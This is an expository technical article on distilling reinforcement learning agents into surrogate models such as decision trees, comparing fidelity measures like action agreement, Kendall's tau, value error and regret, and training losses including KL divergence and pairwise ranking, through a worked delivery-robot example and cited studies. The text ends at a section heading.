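# Action agreement and value ranking in surrogate models of reinforcement learning agents

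## Action values, surrogates and the ways a copy can be faithful

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. The agent is usually a neural network, and people can learn very little from the numbers inside a network about why it acts as it does. Researchers often train a second, simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the agent, and then study the surrogate or use it in the agent's place. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and in that context researchers call the agent the teacher and the surrogate the student.

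A surrogate may copy only the action that the agent picks in each situation, or it may also copy how the agent values every action it could have picked. A surrogate that always picks the same action as the agent can still get the values badly wrong. Less obviously, a surrogate can reproduce the values almost exactly and still pick a different action.

### What the agent's values mean

At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, picks an action, and then receives a number called the reward. Designers choose the rewards so that collecting them amounts to doing the task. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that gets a reward of 1 for each empty can it collects and a reward of -3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement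 Learning*, describes the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

The next reward alone is a poor guide to that sum. Searching on a low battery may turn up a can now and lead to a rescue a minute later. Many agents therefore estimate long-run totals. The action value Q(s,a) is the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. (Most definitions discount later rewards, so that they count for somewhat less.) The state value V(s) is the total to expect when the policy picks the next action too. The difference between them is the advantage, which Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write as

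A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Suppose a delivery robot stands at a junction with four options. Its agent values corridor A at 10.0, corridor B at 9.9, waiting at 4.0 and the stairs, where the robot would fall, at −20. The agent always takes the action with the highest value, so it takes corridor A, and V(s) is 10.0. The advantages are 0, −0.1, −6 and −30. The difference between the best and second-best values, here 0.1, is the action gap, which Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) study in *Increasing the Action Gap*. Corridor B is a near-miss alternative because its value is close to that of the chosen action.

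The value of an action that the agent does not normally take describes taking it once and then following the agent's usual policy. Bellemare and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can either abstain from cake or eat it, which brings an immediate reward and some risk of landing in a bad state permanently. Abstaining is the better policy, so the action value of cake describes eating it once and abstaining ever after. An agent that ate cake every time would do worse than that value. Likewise, the −6 for waiting at the junction is the value of waiting once and then behaving normally, not of waiting habitually.

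The same paper shows that when the gap is small, a small error in the values can rank the wrong action first. At the junction, underestimating corridor A and overestimating corridor B by slightly more than 0.05 each reverses the choice.

Some agents have no action values to copy. A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs a value for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), another widely used training method, adjusts the policy directly, and the policy outputs a probability for each action. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) use the logarithm of those probabilities in place of Q-values when the agent has none. The surrogate can then imitate the order of the actions and the gaps between them, though on a scale only indirectly related to reward.

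### What people want from a surrogate

The most common surrogate is a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an answer, called a leaf. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counted trees in 17 of 34 works that build a surrogate for an agent's policy. The usual method is to run the agent, record each state it visits and the action it takes there, and fit a tree that predicts the action from the state.

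Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, followed this procedure on the video game Ms. Pac-Man. They ran the agent for 1,000 episodes, used a network to reduce each screen to 16 numbers, and fitted a tree to the result. In one state of a PPO agent, feature 13 is 6.81, which is above the threshold of 0.81, so the path through the tree goes right. Feature 7 is 0.00, below the next threshold of 1.97, so the path goes left. Feature 11 is 11.71, below the threshold of 20.08, so the path goes left again, to a leaf marked "action 7".

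A person can follow that by hand, which is why trees are attractive as readable models. They may not learn much, though, when nobody can say what feature 13 stands for. On a simulated moon lander, where the features are speeds and angles, the same method gives something closer to an explanation. But the game has nine actions and the leaf holds only one, so the tree doesn't show whether action 6 would have been nearly as good or fatal. According to Saulières, most surrogate trees have leaves of this sort, and only two of the 17 works approximate action values instead. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) describes the same two ways to turn a network into a tree, either by imitating the agent's actions or by fitting the tree to its Q-values and taking the action with the highest prediction.

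People also build surrogates to prove things about them. Software can check a tree for properties that are hard or infeasible to check in a network. Bastani and colleagues trained a tree to play a simplified version of Pong and tried to prove that it never loses. The verifier found a case in which the tree lost, and making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem. The tree itself is the controller here, so the proof holds whether or not the tree resembles the network it came from.

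Resemblance matters much more when the tree serves as evidence about a network that will remain in use. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled decision trees from the networks that steer groups of five to seven simulated drones. A model checker then calculated a 0.3% probability of collision for the trees, against a limit of 1%. To find out whether this result also held for the networks, they simulated the original networks as well, and the safety figures differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. At depth 15, each tree has about 1,800 internal nodes, so a computer can check it but hardly anyone could read it through.

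A third use of a surrogate is to replace the agent. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) mentions devices with little processing power and tasks that leave no time to run a large network. On cart-pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the agent had 38,531 parameters, and a tree with 6 parameters earned the maximum reward. That tree is sufficient if the only goal is to balance the pole. But Dahlin and colleagues note that good performance does not show how well a surrogate matches or explains the agent, so they also use measures of fidelity.

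### Four measures of fidelity

In state s, the agent picks action π(s) and the surrogate picks π′(s). Q(s,a) is the agent's action value for action a in state s, and Q′(s,a) is the surrogate's score for the same action. There are N test states and n actions.

Action agreement is the share of states in which the two pick the same action:

agreement = (number of states with π′(s) = π(s)) / N

This is what most papers on surrogates mean by "fidelity". Qian and colleagues define their score this way, and so do Farooq and Iqbal, whose trees reached 97.9% on 20,000 held-out examples. It doesn't require action values from the agent or the surrogate, which is probably much of the reason it is popular.

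A high agreement score can mean very little. One of the agents that Qian and colleagues trained on Ms. Pac-Man took the same action throughout its recorded play, so every surrogate matched it trivially, and they set that case aside as uninformative. Agreement also treats all mistakes alike. On the moon lander, their tree matched a DQN agent's action in 78.0% of states, while a logistic regression (a simple weighted-sum model) matched it in only 73.0%. Yet the tree earned 45.6% of the agent's return and the logistic regression earned 198.4%. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense for choosing a controller, but it seems wrong for understanding the agent, because a surrogate that earns twice the agent's return is evidently doing something else.

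Ranking fidelity asks whether the surrogate puts all the actions in the agent's order. The usual statistic is Kendall's tau. Take every pair of actions, and call a pair concordant if surrogate and agent place the same action higher, and discordant if they do not. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

τ(s) = (C − D) / (C + D)

If no actions tie, C + D equals the total number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2. Tau is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when they are reversed, and 0 when C = D. Other rank correlations treat ties or top places differently. Tau is computed for one state, so a score for the whole surrogate requires averaging over states. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026), which compares a teacher's scores with rewards, similarly computes tau for each prompt and averages over prompts.

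With two actions, as in cart-pole, tau adds nothing to agreement, since there is only one pair to rank. With n actions, a surrogate that picks the right action also ranks the n − 1 pairs containing that action correctly, but it may get every other pair wrong. Its tau can then be as low as (4 − n)/n, which is 0 for four actions and about −0.56 for the nine actions of Ms. Pac-Man.

Value error compares the numbers themselves, usually as a squared difference averaged over actions:

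value error(s) = (1/n) × Σₐ (Q′(s,a) − Q(s,a))²

Some papers use the phrase more narrowly. Dahlin and colleagues compare state values, which they estimate by running the agent and the surrogate from the same starting points. They prefer state values because these reflect the actions a controller takes. Two controllers that always act alike have the same state values, whatever scores they give to the alternatives, so this measure cannot detect errors in the scores of actions that neither takes. On mountain car, a task in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, they found that action agreement predicted performance better than the difference in state values did.

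Regret measures what the surrogate's choice costs, by the agent's own estimate:

regret(s) = Q(s,π(s)) − Q(s,π′(s))

Bastani and colleagues use this quantity as a loss, in the form V(s) − Q(s,π′(s)). It is 0 when the actions agree and small when the surrogate picks an action with nearly the same value. It is never negative for an agent that always takes its highest-valued action, so by this measure no surrogate can beat such an agent. But the logistic regression on the moon lander beat its agent by a wide margin. Unless the test episodes were unrepresentative, that agent's values must have been wrong somewhere, and errors in the values carry over into regret.

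### Which states go into the average

All four measures average over a set of states, and papers choose that set differently. Farooq and Iqbal tested on states from recorded episodes. Where the task allowed it, Dahlin and colleagues used an even grid over all possible states, with ten steps along each of cart-pole's four dimensions. But each cart-pole episode starts within 0.05 of the centre, while the grid extends to 2.4 on either side. Dahlin and colleagues suspect that a competent controller rarely reaches many of the grid states, and that this may be why their fidelity scores did not track performance more closely.

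Recorded episodes of the agent can also leave out states that the surrogate would reach. If the agent always takes corridor A, the test set may contain no states along corridor B, but a surrogate that turns into B soon meets them. Bastani and colleagues proved that the average regret over the states the surrogate itself visits, multiplied by the number of steps in an episode, exactly equals the total reward the surrogate loses relative to the agent. This is therefore the average to use when performance is the concern. The result assumes true long-run values, which a network's estimates only approximate. It also doesn't show whether the surrogate ranks the actions in the agent's order, because regret is computed only for the action the surrogate picks.

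### Three surrogates at the junction

Three hypothetical surrogates score the robot's four options at the junction. The value error in the table is the squared version defined above.

| | Corridor A | Corridor B | Wait | Stairs | Picks | Tau | Value error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 10.0 | 9.9 | 4.0 | −20 | A | | | |
| Surrogate X | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 | A | 0 | 220.8 | 0 |
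| Surrogate Y | 9.9 | 10.0 | 4 | −20 | B | 0.67 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| Surrogate Z | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | A | 1 | 130.1 | 0 |

Surrogate X picks corridor A, as the agent does, so in this state its agreement is perfect and its regret is 0. X ranks the actions A, stairs, wait, B, while the agent ranks them A, B, wait, stairs. The three pairs that involve corridor A are concordant and the other three are discordant, so tau is (3 − 3)/6 = 0. This is the lowest tau possible for a surrogate that picks the right action out of four. X would mislead anyone who used it to compare the alternatives, because it values the stairs almost as highly as corridor A. If corridor A were blocked, X would send the robot down the stairs, with a regret of 29.9 relative to corridor B.

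X is an extreme case, but action-only training does not rule it out. In one Ms. Pac-Man state, the logistic regression that Qian and colleagues fitted gives a probability of 0.65 to action 6, 0.23 to action 0, 0.13 to action 8 and almost nothing to action 7. The training data contained only the actions that the agent took, so the 0.23 reflects how often the agent picked action 0 in states that the model treats as similar. The data did not include how highly the agent values action 0 in this state, so the probabilities may not rank the actions as the agent would.

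Surrogate Y picks corridor B and scores 0 on agreement. It puts five of the six pairs in the right order, which gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67, and its choice is worth 0.1 less than the agent's. Its scores for waiting and for the stairs are exactly right. Y is a better account of this agent than X for almost any purpose, but action agreement ranks X higher. The exception is predicting which corridor the robot will enter, perhaps because another robot is coming the other way. Y gets that prediction wrong, even though the two corridors are nearly tied in value.

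Surrogate Z ranks all the actions correctly, so agreement and tau are both perfect and regret is 0. But its scores don't show how dangerous the stairs are. The agent values the stairs 24 below waiting and 30 below corridor A. Z scores the stairs only one step below waiting, the same gap it puts between corridor A and corridor B, so a reader of Z would worry as much about taking the wrong corridor as about choosing the stairs over waiting. Multiplying Z's scores by a constant would not fix this, because the gap between the two corridors is a third of the range from best to worst in Z, but a three-hundredth of the range in the agent.

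Value error is the only one of the four measures that detects the fault in Z, but it has a weakness too. A surrogate that adds 50 to each of the agent's values keeps the agent's choice, its order and all the differences between its values, but has a value error of 2,500, more than ten times that of X. This happens because value error combines the overall level of the scores with the differences between them. Comparing advantages removes the problem, as long as the agent's V(s) is subtracted from the agent's values and the surrogate's own state value, here its highest score, is subtracted from the surrogate's scores. The extra 50 then cancels, leaving only the differences.

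A surrogate can preserve the agent's choice of action, its ranking of the actions, and the size of the differences between their values. Exact differences determine the order, and an exact order determines the action, but approximate differences can give the wrong order, and an approximate order can give the wrong action. Surrogate Y, for example, is within 0.1 of the agent on every value but still gets the action wrong, because the action gap is no larger than its errors. A surrogate simple enough to read will nearly always be approximate, and training that uses its limited capacity to preserve one of these three properties may leave little for the others.

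## Training on the best action, on all values, or on something between

Training adjusts a surrogate's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures the surrogate's errors. The loss determines how much each error counts, and therefore what the surrogate preserves when it can't preserve everything. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2015) compared three losses on Atari games, and those three are still the usual options.

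A trained DQN played each game, producing a record of the screens it encountered and the value it assigned to every action. A new network was then trained on this record. The three losses differ in how much of the information in the recorded values they use.

### The three losses

The smallest target is the identity of the agent's best action. The surrogate's scores first have to become probabilities, and the standard tool for this is the softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

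P′(a|s) = exp(Q′(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(Q′(s,b))

If a* is the action that the agent values most in state s, the negative log likelihood is

L_best = − Σₛ ln P′(a*|s)

At the junction, a surrogate that gives corridor A a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. The loss does not depend on how the surrogate divides the remaining probability among corridor B, waiting and the stairs.

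Squared error is the value error defined earlier, added up over actions and states instead of averaged:

L_sq = Σₛ Σₐ (Q(s,a) − Q′(s,a))²

The full set of Q-values is the most complete of the three targets. Rusu and colleagues warn that it is also difficult to train on, because Q-values have no fixed range and their scale can be unstable.

The third loss lies in between. It turns the agent's values into probabilities as well, but divides them by a temperature τ first:

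P(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

The surrogate then has to match these probabilities. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical:

L_KL = Σₛ Σₐ P(a|s) ln [P(a|s) / P′(a|s)]

Only the agent's values are divided by τ, so a perfect surrogate has scores equal to Q(s,a)/τ plus any constant. At a temperature of 0.01, the gaps between its scores would be 100 times the agent's, and multiplying them by 0.01 would recover the agent's gaps exactly. In principle, the KL loss discards only the overall level of the values, but in practice it discards much more because training does little to correct errors on actions with tiny probabilities.

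### The result on Atari

Rusu and colleagues compared the losses on four games, using surrogates with the same architecture as the agents. They started the test games from positions that human experts had reached, so a network could not score well by replaying a memorised sequence. The table gives each surrogate's score as a percentage of its agent's.

| Game | Squared error | Best action | KL, temperature 0.01 |
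|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 33.9 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| Freeway | 99.4 | 101.4 | 103.5 |
| Pong | 94.4 | 94.9 | 100.9 |
| Q*bert | 122.2 | 147.6 | 155.0 |

The surrogates rank in the same order in every game, but the gaps vary widely. On Breakout, the surrogate trained with squared error scored two thirds lower than the agent. On Pong, it scored half a point less than the one trained with the best-action loss, and on Freeway all three surrogates were within about four points of the agent.

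Training on squared error gave the worst results, even though it reduced the error. Rusu and colleagues explain that the agent's choice often depends on very small differences between values, which add little to a squared error. Such small differences are common on Atari, where the agent makes about 15 decisions a second. One bad decision does little harm if the agent can correct it a fifteenth of a second later, so the values of all the actions in a state tend to be close together. A surrogate can then achieve a low squared error by predicting how well the game is going and giving every action roughly that value, while choosing almost at random.

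The junction is a small example of this. Surrogate Y swaps the two corridors and has a total squared error of 0.02. A surrogate whose only mistake is scoring the stairs at −19 instead of −20 has a squared error of 1, fifty times as large, but that mistake could never affect what the robot does.

Rusu and colleagues also see a problem with the best-action loss, which treats one action as correct and all the others as equally wrong. If two actions are nearly tied, errors in the agent's values may determine which comes first, and the surrogate has to learn that order as if it were correct. This may be why the KL loss did better, since it can train the surrogate to give nearly tied actions similar probabilities.

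That explanation is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The KL loss has a temperature, which Rusu and colleagues picked from four candidates using these same four games, while the other two losses have no such setting. When they trained a single network on three games at once, the KL loss again did better overall, averaging 116.9% of the agents' scores against 105.1% for the best-action loss, but the best-action loss was slightly better on Freeway. They did not try squared error in that setting.

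More importantly for explanation, Rusu and colleagues measured only the game score. They did not report how often the surrogate and the agent chose the same action, or whether they ranked the actions alike. On Q*bert all three surrogates outscored the agent, which is odd for copies even though it means they played better. If surrogates were judged by how close their scores were to the agent's, squared error would do best on both Freeway and Q*bert.

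The surrogates in this comparison were also as large as the agents, so it doesn't show which loss works best for smaller surrogates. Rusu and colleagues did train smaller networks, but only with the KL loss. Over ten games, networks with 25%, 7% and 4% of the agent's parameters averaged 108%, 102% and 84% of its score. Squared error raises different problems in a small tree.

### How the temperature changes the target

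People who distil image classifiers usually raise the softmax temperature, because a trained classifier gives nearly all the probability to one class and a higher temperature makes the rest of its output visible. Q-values need a low temperature, according to *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (Gevaert, Peck and Saeys, 2022), because the differences between them are often so small that an ordinary softmax is nearly flat.

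The delivery robot's values of 10.0, 9.9, 4.0 and −20 produce these targets:

| Temperature | Corridor A | Corridor B | Wait | Stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.386 | 0.382 | 0.212 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.001 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 6 × 10⁻²⁷ | 4 × 10⁻¹³¹ |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 3 × 10⁻²⁶¹ | 10⁻¹³⁰³ |

At a temperature of 0.01, which Rusu and colleagues chose, the target puts almost all the probability on corridor A. A surrogate that learned this target perfectly would make the agent look certain, even though the agent's values for the corridors are nearly equal.

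The relation behind the table is simple. If action b is worth g less than the best action, then

P(b|s) / P(a*|s) = exp(−g/τ)

An action other than the best one gets noticeable probability in the target only if its value trails the best action's by at most a few times the temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, an action that trails by 0.01 gets about 37% as much probability as the best one, an action that trails by 0.05 gets less than 1% as much, and an action that trails by 0.1 gets almost none. The KL loss and the best-action loss are therefore nearly the same in states where the best action leads by more than about 0.05. The 17-point difference between their results on Breakout presumably came from states where the values were closer, though Rusu and colleagues don't report how common those states were.

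A low temperature discards the order of the actions other than the best one. The KL loss changes the surrogate's score for an action in proportion to the difference between the surrogate's probability and the target. At a temperature of 0.01, the targets for waiting and for the stairs are so small that the single-precision arithmetic used for most neural networks rounds both to zero, so the target for this state no longer ranks the stairs below waiting. Training lowers both scores until their probabilities are negligible, then stops changing them.

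Raising the temperature only partly solves this. At a temperature of 10, the stairs are clearly the worst option, but the two corridors differ by only 0.004, so a small error in the surrogate could easily reverse their order. With gaps as different as 0.1 and 24, no single temperature makes both easy to learn.

The right temperature also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every gap between action values by ten, which has the same effect on the target as dividing the temperature by ten. A temperature that works on Atari may therefore be much too low or too high elsewhere. Gevaert and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 on three standard control tasks.

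Gevaert and colleagues use a surrogate made of fuzzy rules, which are if-then rules whose conditions can be partly true. Two to six rules came close to the agent's performance. Each rule gives every action a score, but they interpret a rule by naming only its highest-scoring action. The explanation may therefore leave out information about the other actions, even when the training target contains some.

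### Ranking the actions in pairs

A fourth option trains the surrogate on the agent's order directly. For every pair of actions in which the agent values a above b, the loss adds a term that shrinks as the surrogate scores a further above b:

L_rank(s) = Σ ln(1 + exp(Q′(s,b) − Q′(s,a))), summed over all pairs with Q(s,a) > Q(s,b)

A term is 0.69 when the surrogate scores the two actions equally, close to zero when it ranks them correctly by a wide margin, and roughly equal to the size of the error when it has them badly reversed. Four actions make six pairs, and the 18 actions available in some Atari games make 153.

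Lin and Zhou (2019), in *Ranking Policy Gradient*, use the same function to train agents. They model the probability that action a ranks above action b as exp(d)/(1 + exp(d)), where d is the difference between their scores, and each term of the ranking loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. They work with order because, on complicated tasks, an agent's values often rank the actions sensibly even though the numbers are inaccurate. They also point out that the scores are not estimates of return. Unlike an advantage, a difference between two scores doesn't measure how much reward depends on the choice of action.

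L_rank ignores the size of the gaps between the agent's values, so the two corridors, which differ by 0.1, count as much as corridor A and the stairs, which differ by 30. Since a wider margin always reduces the loss, training keeps pushing the surrogate's values for the two corridors apart. The surrogate can then rank every action correctly without showing that the agent nearly chose corridor B.

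The pairwise loss therefore preserves the order of all the actions but not which ones are nearly tied, whereas the low-temperature KL loss preserves near-ties with the best action but not the order of the lower-valued actions. One remedy is to weight each pair in the pairwise loss by the difference between its two values, much as some other losses weight each wrong choice by how much worse it is than the best one. Another is to add squared error to the pairwise loss. Rusu and colleagues considered combining the best-action loss with squared error, but didn't test it because the KL loss already worked well.

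The three hypothetical surrogates from the junction show how much the losses can disagree. X picks the correct corridor but values the stairs at 8. Y has nearly perfect values but swaps the order of the corridors. Z ranks the actions correctly but spaces their scores evenly. Here, squared error is averaged over actions and the pairwise loss over pairs of actions.

| | Best action | KL at 0.01 | KL at 1 | Squared error | Pairwise ranking |
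|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate X | 0.13 | 0.13 | 4.18 | 220.8 | 2.70 |
| Surrogate Y | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.12 |
| Surrogate Z | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 130.1 | 0.21 |

X ranks first under the best-action loss and under the KL loss at temperature 0.01, and the two losses give almost identical values. Under the other three losses, Y ranks first and X last. KL at temperature 1 barely penalises Y for choosing the wrong corridor, which is reasonable if near-ties don't matter but a serious weakness if the surrogate has to predict the agent's choice.

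The pairwise loss is lower for Y than for Z, even though Z's order is perfect, because Z's margins are narrow. Multiplying both surrogates' scores by ten would reduce Z's loss to 0.00002 and raise Y's to 0.22. Training can increase the scale in this way, so the loss eventually becomes lower for the correct order. Partway through training, however, the loss is a poor measure of ranking fidelity, and Kendall's tau is a better one.

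The clearest recent use of a pairwise loss is in training agents. *RankQ* (Choi and Xu, 2026) starts with recordings of a robot's successes and failures, then lets the robot practise. For each action from a successful attempt, Choi and Xu construct worse alternatives by adding a little noise, adding twice as much noise, drawing a random action, or borrowing an action from an unrelated state. The pairwise loss trains the value network to rank the successful action above all of these, the slightly noisy action above the noisier one, and the noisier one above the random one. They add this loss to the usual temporal-difference loss, which fits each value to the reward received plus the estimated value of what comes next.

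In simulation, with 200 recorded attempts and 800 practice attempts, the method raised success at stacking cubes from 24% to 94%, while the best competing method reached about 30%. With much more data, the lead shrank to 13.7 percentage points. On a real robot, an early version of the policy succeeded in 88.9% of trials. The fully trained version succeeded in 84.7%, the same as the competing method tested there.

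These results show that a pairwise loss can produce useful values, but they aren't evidence about surrogates. The actions were ranked by assuming that those close to a successful action are better than distant ones, which Choi and Xu acknowledge can fail. Training also used a temporal-difference loss to keep the size of the values tied to reward. A surrogate would take its ranking from the agent's own values, and nothing would anchor the size of its values unless its loss included squared error or something similar.

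### Later comparisons of the three losses

Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*, repeated the three-way comparison while building a tool for explaining agents. Their agents took images as input, while their surrogates took a short list of positions and speeds. They tested a DQN and two agents that learn a policy directly, PPO and A2C, on Pong and two simulated driving tasks. They set the temperature to 0.01 for the DQN and 0.7 for PPO and A2C. The table gives the surrogate's average reward as a percentage of the agent's, over five training runs.

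| Agent and task | Squared error | Best action | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Pong | 28.8 | 52.5 | 109.0 |
| DQN, highway | 93.9 | 94.5 | 92.4 |
| DQN, roundabout | 93.6 | 91.5 | 89.2 |
| PPO, Pong | 92.7 | 91.8 | 92.7 |
| PPO, highway | 101.6 | 99.8 | 98.9 |
| PPO, roundabout | 85.6 | 82.7 | 95.2 |
| A2C, Pong | 95.6 | 79.0 | 85.9 |
| A2C, highway | 96.0 | 96.1 | 96.8 |
| A2C, roundabout | 97.2 | 98.2 | 99.3 |

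The DQN on Pong reproduces the 2015 order with far larger gaps, but that order mostly doesn't hold elsewhere. KL is best in four of the nine cases, squared error in three and the best-action loss in one, with one tie. KL is the worst of the three losses for the DQN on both driving tasks. Many of the differences are only a point or two, and the driving tests used few episodes, so the exact order in those rows doesn't mean much. Still, the evidence rules out a general rule that KL wins and squared error fails.

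Squared error worked best with PPO and A2C, where surrogates trained with it always earned at least 85% of the agent's reward. This is probably because these agents have no Q-values to copy. Squared error instead compares the outputs of their policy networks, which only set the probabilities of the actions. The problem Rusu and colleagues described, in which large values hide small but decisive differences, is specific to agents that choose actions by comparing estimates of long-run reward.

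Samadi and colleagues also ran a test that gives more information about the alternative actions. They changed a state slightly until the surrogate switched to a different action, then checked whether the agent switched to that action too. For the A2C agent on the roundabout, all three losses had produced surrogates with at least 97% of the agent's reward, but the agent made the same switch in only 68% of cases. Across the nine combinations of agent and task, this figure ranged from about 61% to 97%. A surrogate can evidently earn almost the same reward as the agent and still be wrong about which changes to a state would make the agent switch actions.

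Other researchers have simply adopted the KL loss. Khosravi, Demirel and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks*, distilled a DQN that chooses among 28 transmission settings for mobile phone signals. They cite the 2015 recommendation of a low temperature and test no other loss. Their smallest surrogate had about one thirtieth of the agent's parameters and kept average data rates within 1% of the agent's. A network of the same size trained directly by reinforcement learning fell 10 to 25% short. This is good evidence that distillation works for compression. As evidence of fidelity, they show that the agent and surrogate choose each setting with similar frequency. But two controllers can do that and still disagree in most states, and the comparison omits the settings that neither chose.

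### When the agent chooses at random

A DQN normally takes its best action, so a record of its choices doesn't show which action it ranked second. PPO agents usually sample from their probabilities during training, and some also sample when deployed. If such an agent picks corridor A 52% of the time and corridor B 47% of the time, a long enough record of its choices will show those proportions. The average of −ln P′ over sampled actions equals the KL loss plus a constant that doesn't depend on the surrogate. Training on sampled actions, unlike training on the best action, therefore teaches the surrogate to match the full distribution, though with more noise than training on the probabilities themselves.

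Language models are the most studied case. A language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of many thousands, so it is a policy with a very large set of actions. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) describes ordinary fine-tuning on text written by a teacher model as distillation that uses one sampled token in place of the teacher's whole distribution. This avoids computing and storing the teacher's probabilities for the entire vocabulary. However, according to *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026), the resulting training signal is noisy, though correct on average, and can make the student's output less varied.

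*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) compared matching the teacher's full distribution with training on a single token, using the language model Qwen3-4B. Matching the full distribution scored slightly higher on both measures, with 84.1 against 82.1 on one and 60.0 against 57.3 on the other. This doesn't quite test full distribution against top choice, because the student sampled the token and the teacher only scored it, so the token was not necessarily the teacher's top choice. The training rules also differed. The scores measure success at the task, so they don't show which student ranked the alternatives more like its teacher.

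A common compromise is to keep only the k most probable tokens. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a way to retain several alternatives with far fewer resources than the full vocabulary requires. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) also applies a temperature only to the teacher, as Rusu and colleagues did. In a surrogate, keeping only the top k actions would preserve the near-miss alternatives, which are usually what a reader wants to see first. It would remove any record of which actions the agent rated as disastrous, starting with the stairs at the junction.

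Another limitation of a stored action is that it depends on which policy chose it. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) trained some networks on a PPO agent's full vector of probabilities and others on recorded actions. Half of one dataset came from the agent's own play and half from a separate policy that only explored. Networks trained on recorded actions did much worse with this mixture because they also copied the exploring policy. Networks trained on probabilities avoided this problem because the agent can output its probabilities for any state, regardless of which policy reached it. The agent can also output its best action for any state, so the advantage comes from being able to query the agent rather than from training on full probabilities.

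### Faithful copies of a flawed agent

The loss interacts with the choice of training states and with the direction in which it compares the distributions. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) studied both choices on 1,000 randomly generated grid worlds with four moves, collecting training states by following the teacher, following the student, or moving at random.

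Following the student was the fastest way to regain the teacher's performance, taking about a third as many steps as following the teacher and about a tenth as many as moving at random. Random movement eventually gave the best match over the whole grid, but very slowly, and Czarnecki and colleagues note that it doesn't scale to large problems. Following the teacher was best only for matching it along its own paths. Like recorded test episodes, those paths contain little about how the teacher would act elsewhere, which matters when people want to know what it would have done after a different choice.

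The direction of the comparison can matter as much as the target. Suppose the loss averages the negative logarithm of the agent's probabilities, weighted by the surrogate's probabilities instead of the agent's. At temperature 1, the loss is 0.65 for corridor A and 0.75 for corridor B, so the surrogate does best by choosing corridor A every time, even though it was trained on the agent's full distribution. Czarnecki and colleagues prove this result in general, and show that the KL divergence avoids it when the number of actions is finite, because it includes a term that lowers the loss when the surrogate spreads its probability. The method they found most reliable overall nevertheless uses the version that favours the top choice. That version suits a surrogate meant to replace the agent, but would be a poor choice for one meant to show the agent's preferences.

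They also tested what happens when the teacher is flawed, by changing its preferred action in 25% of the states it visited. The scores of students trained to fully copy the teacher rose at first, then fell to around 2 to 4 points because the students had learned its mistakes. Someone choosing a loss by score would have stopped training early or picked a different method, and ended up with a less faithful copy.

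Czarnecki and colleagues fixed the performance problem by using state values to decide when to imitate. The student copied the teacher only in states where the teacher's expected total reward was higher than its own, and it reached about 7 points. It never had to reproduce the values themselves. The resulting policy collects more reward than a full copy, but by design it omits the teacher's behavior in states where the teacher performs badly, and those are often the states that someone inspecting an agent most needs to see.

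## Weighting each disagreement by what it costs

A surrogate can benefit from the agent's values without reproducing them. Training can use the values to weight each disagreement by how much value would be lost by taking the surrogate's action instead of the agent's. A surrogate with limited capacity then gives up agreement first where the loss is small. The finished surrogate still outputs only an action.

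Counting disagreements without weighting them by their consequences can make a bad surrogate look accurate. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) describes a program that learns to drive near a cliff by imitating an expert. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert steers straight ahead, which is easy to copy. A surrogate that drives off the cliff immediately may therefore agree with the expert almost all the time. Researchers still use unweighted matching, even in safety work. Farooq and Iqbal fitted their drone controllers by minimising the number of disagreements over 100,000 recorded decisions, so a disagreement just before a collision counts the same as one in open air.

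### Collecting the states that the surrogate reaches

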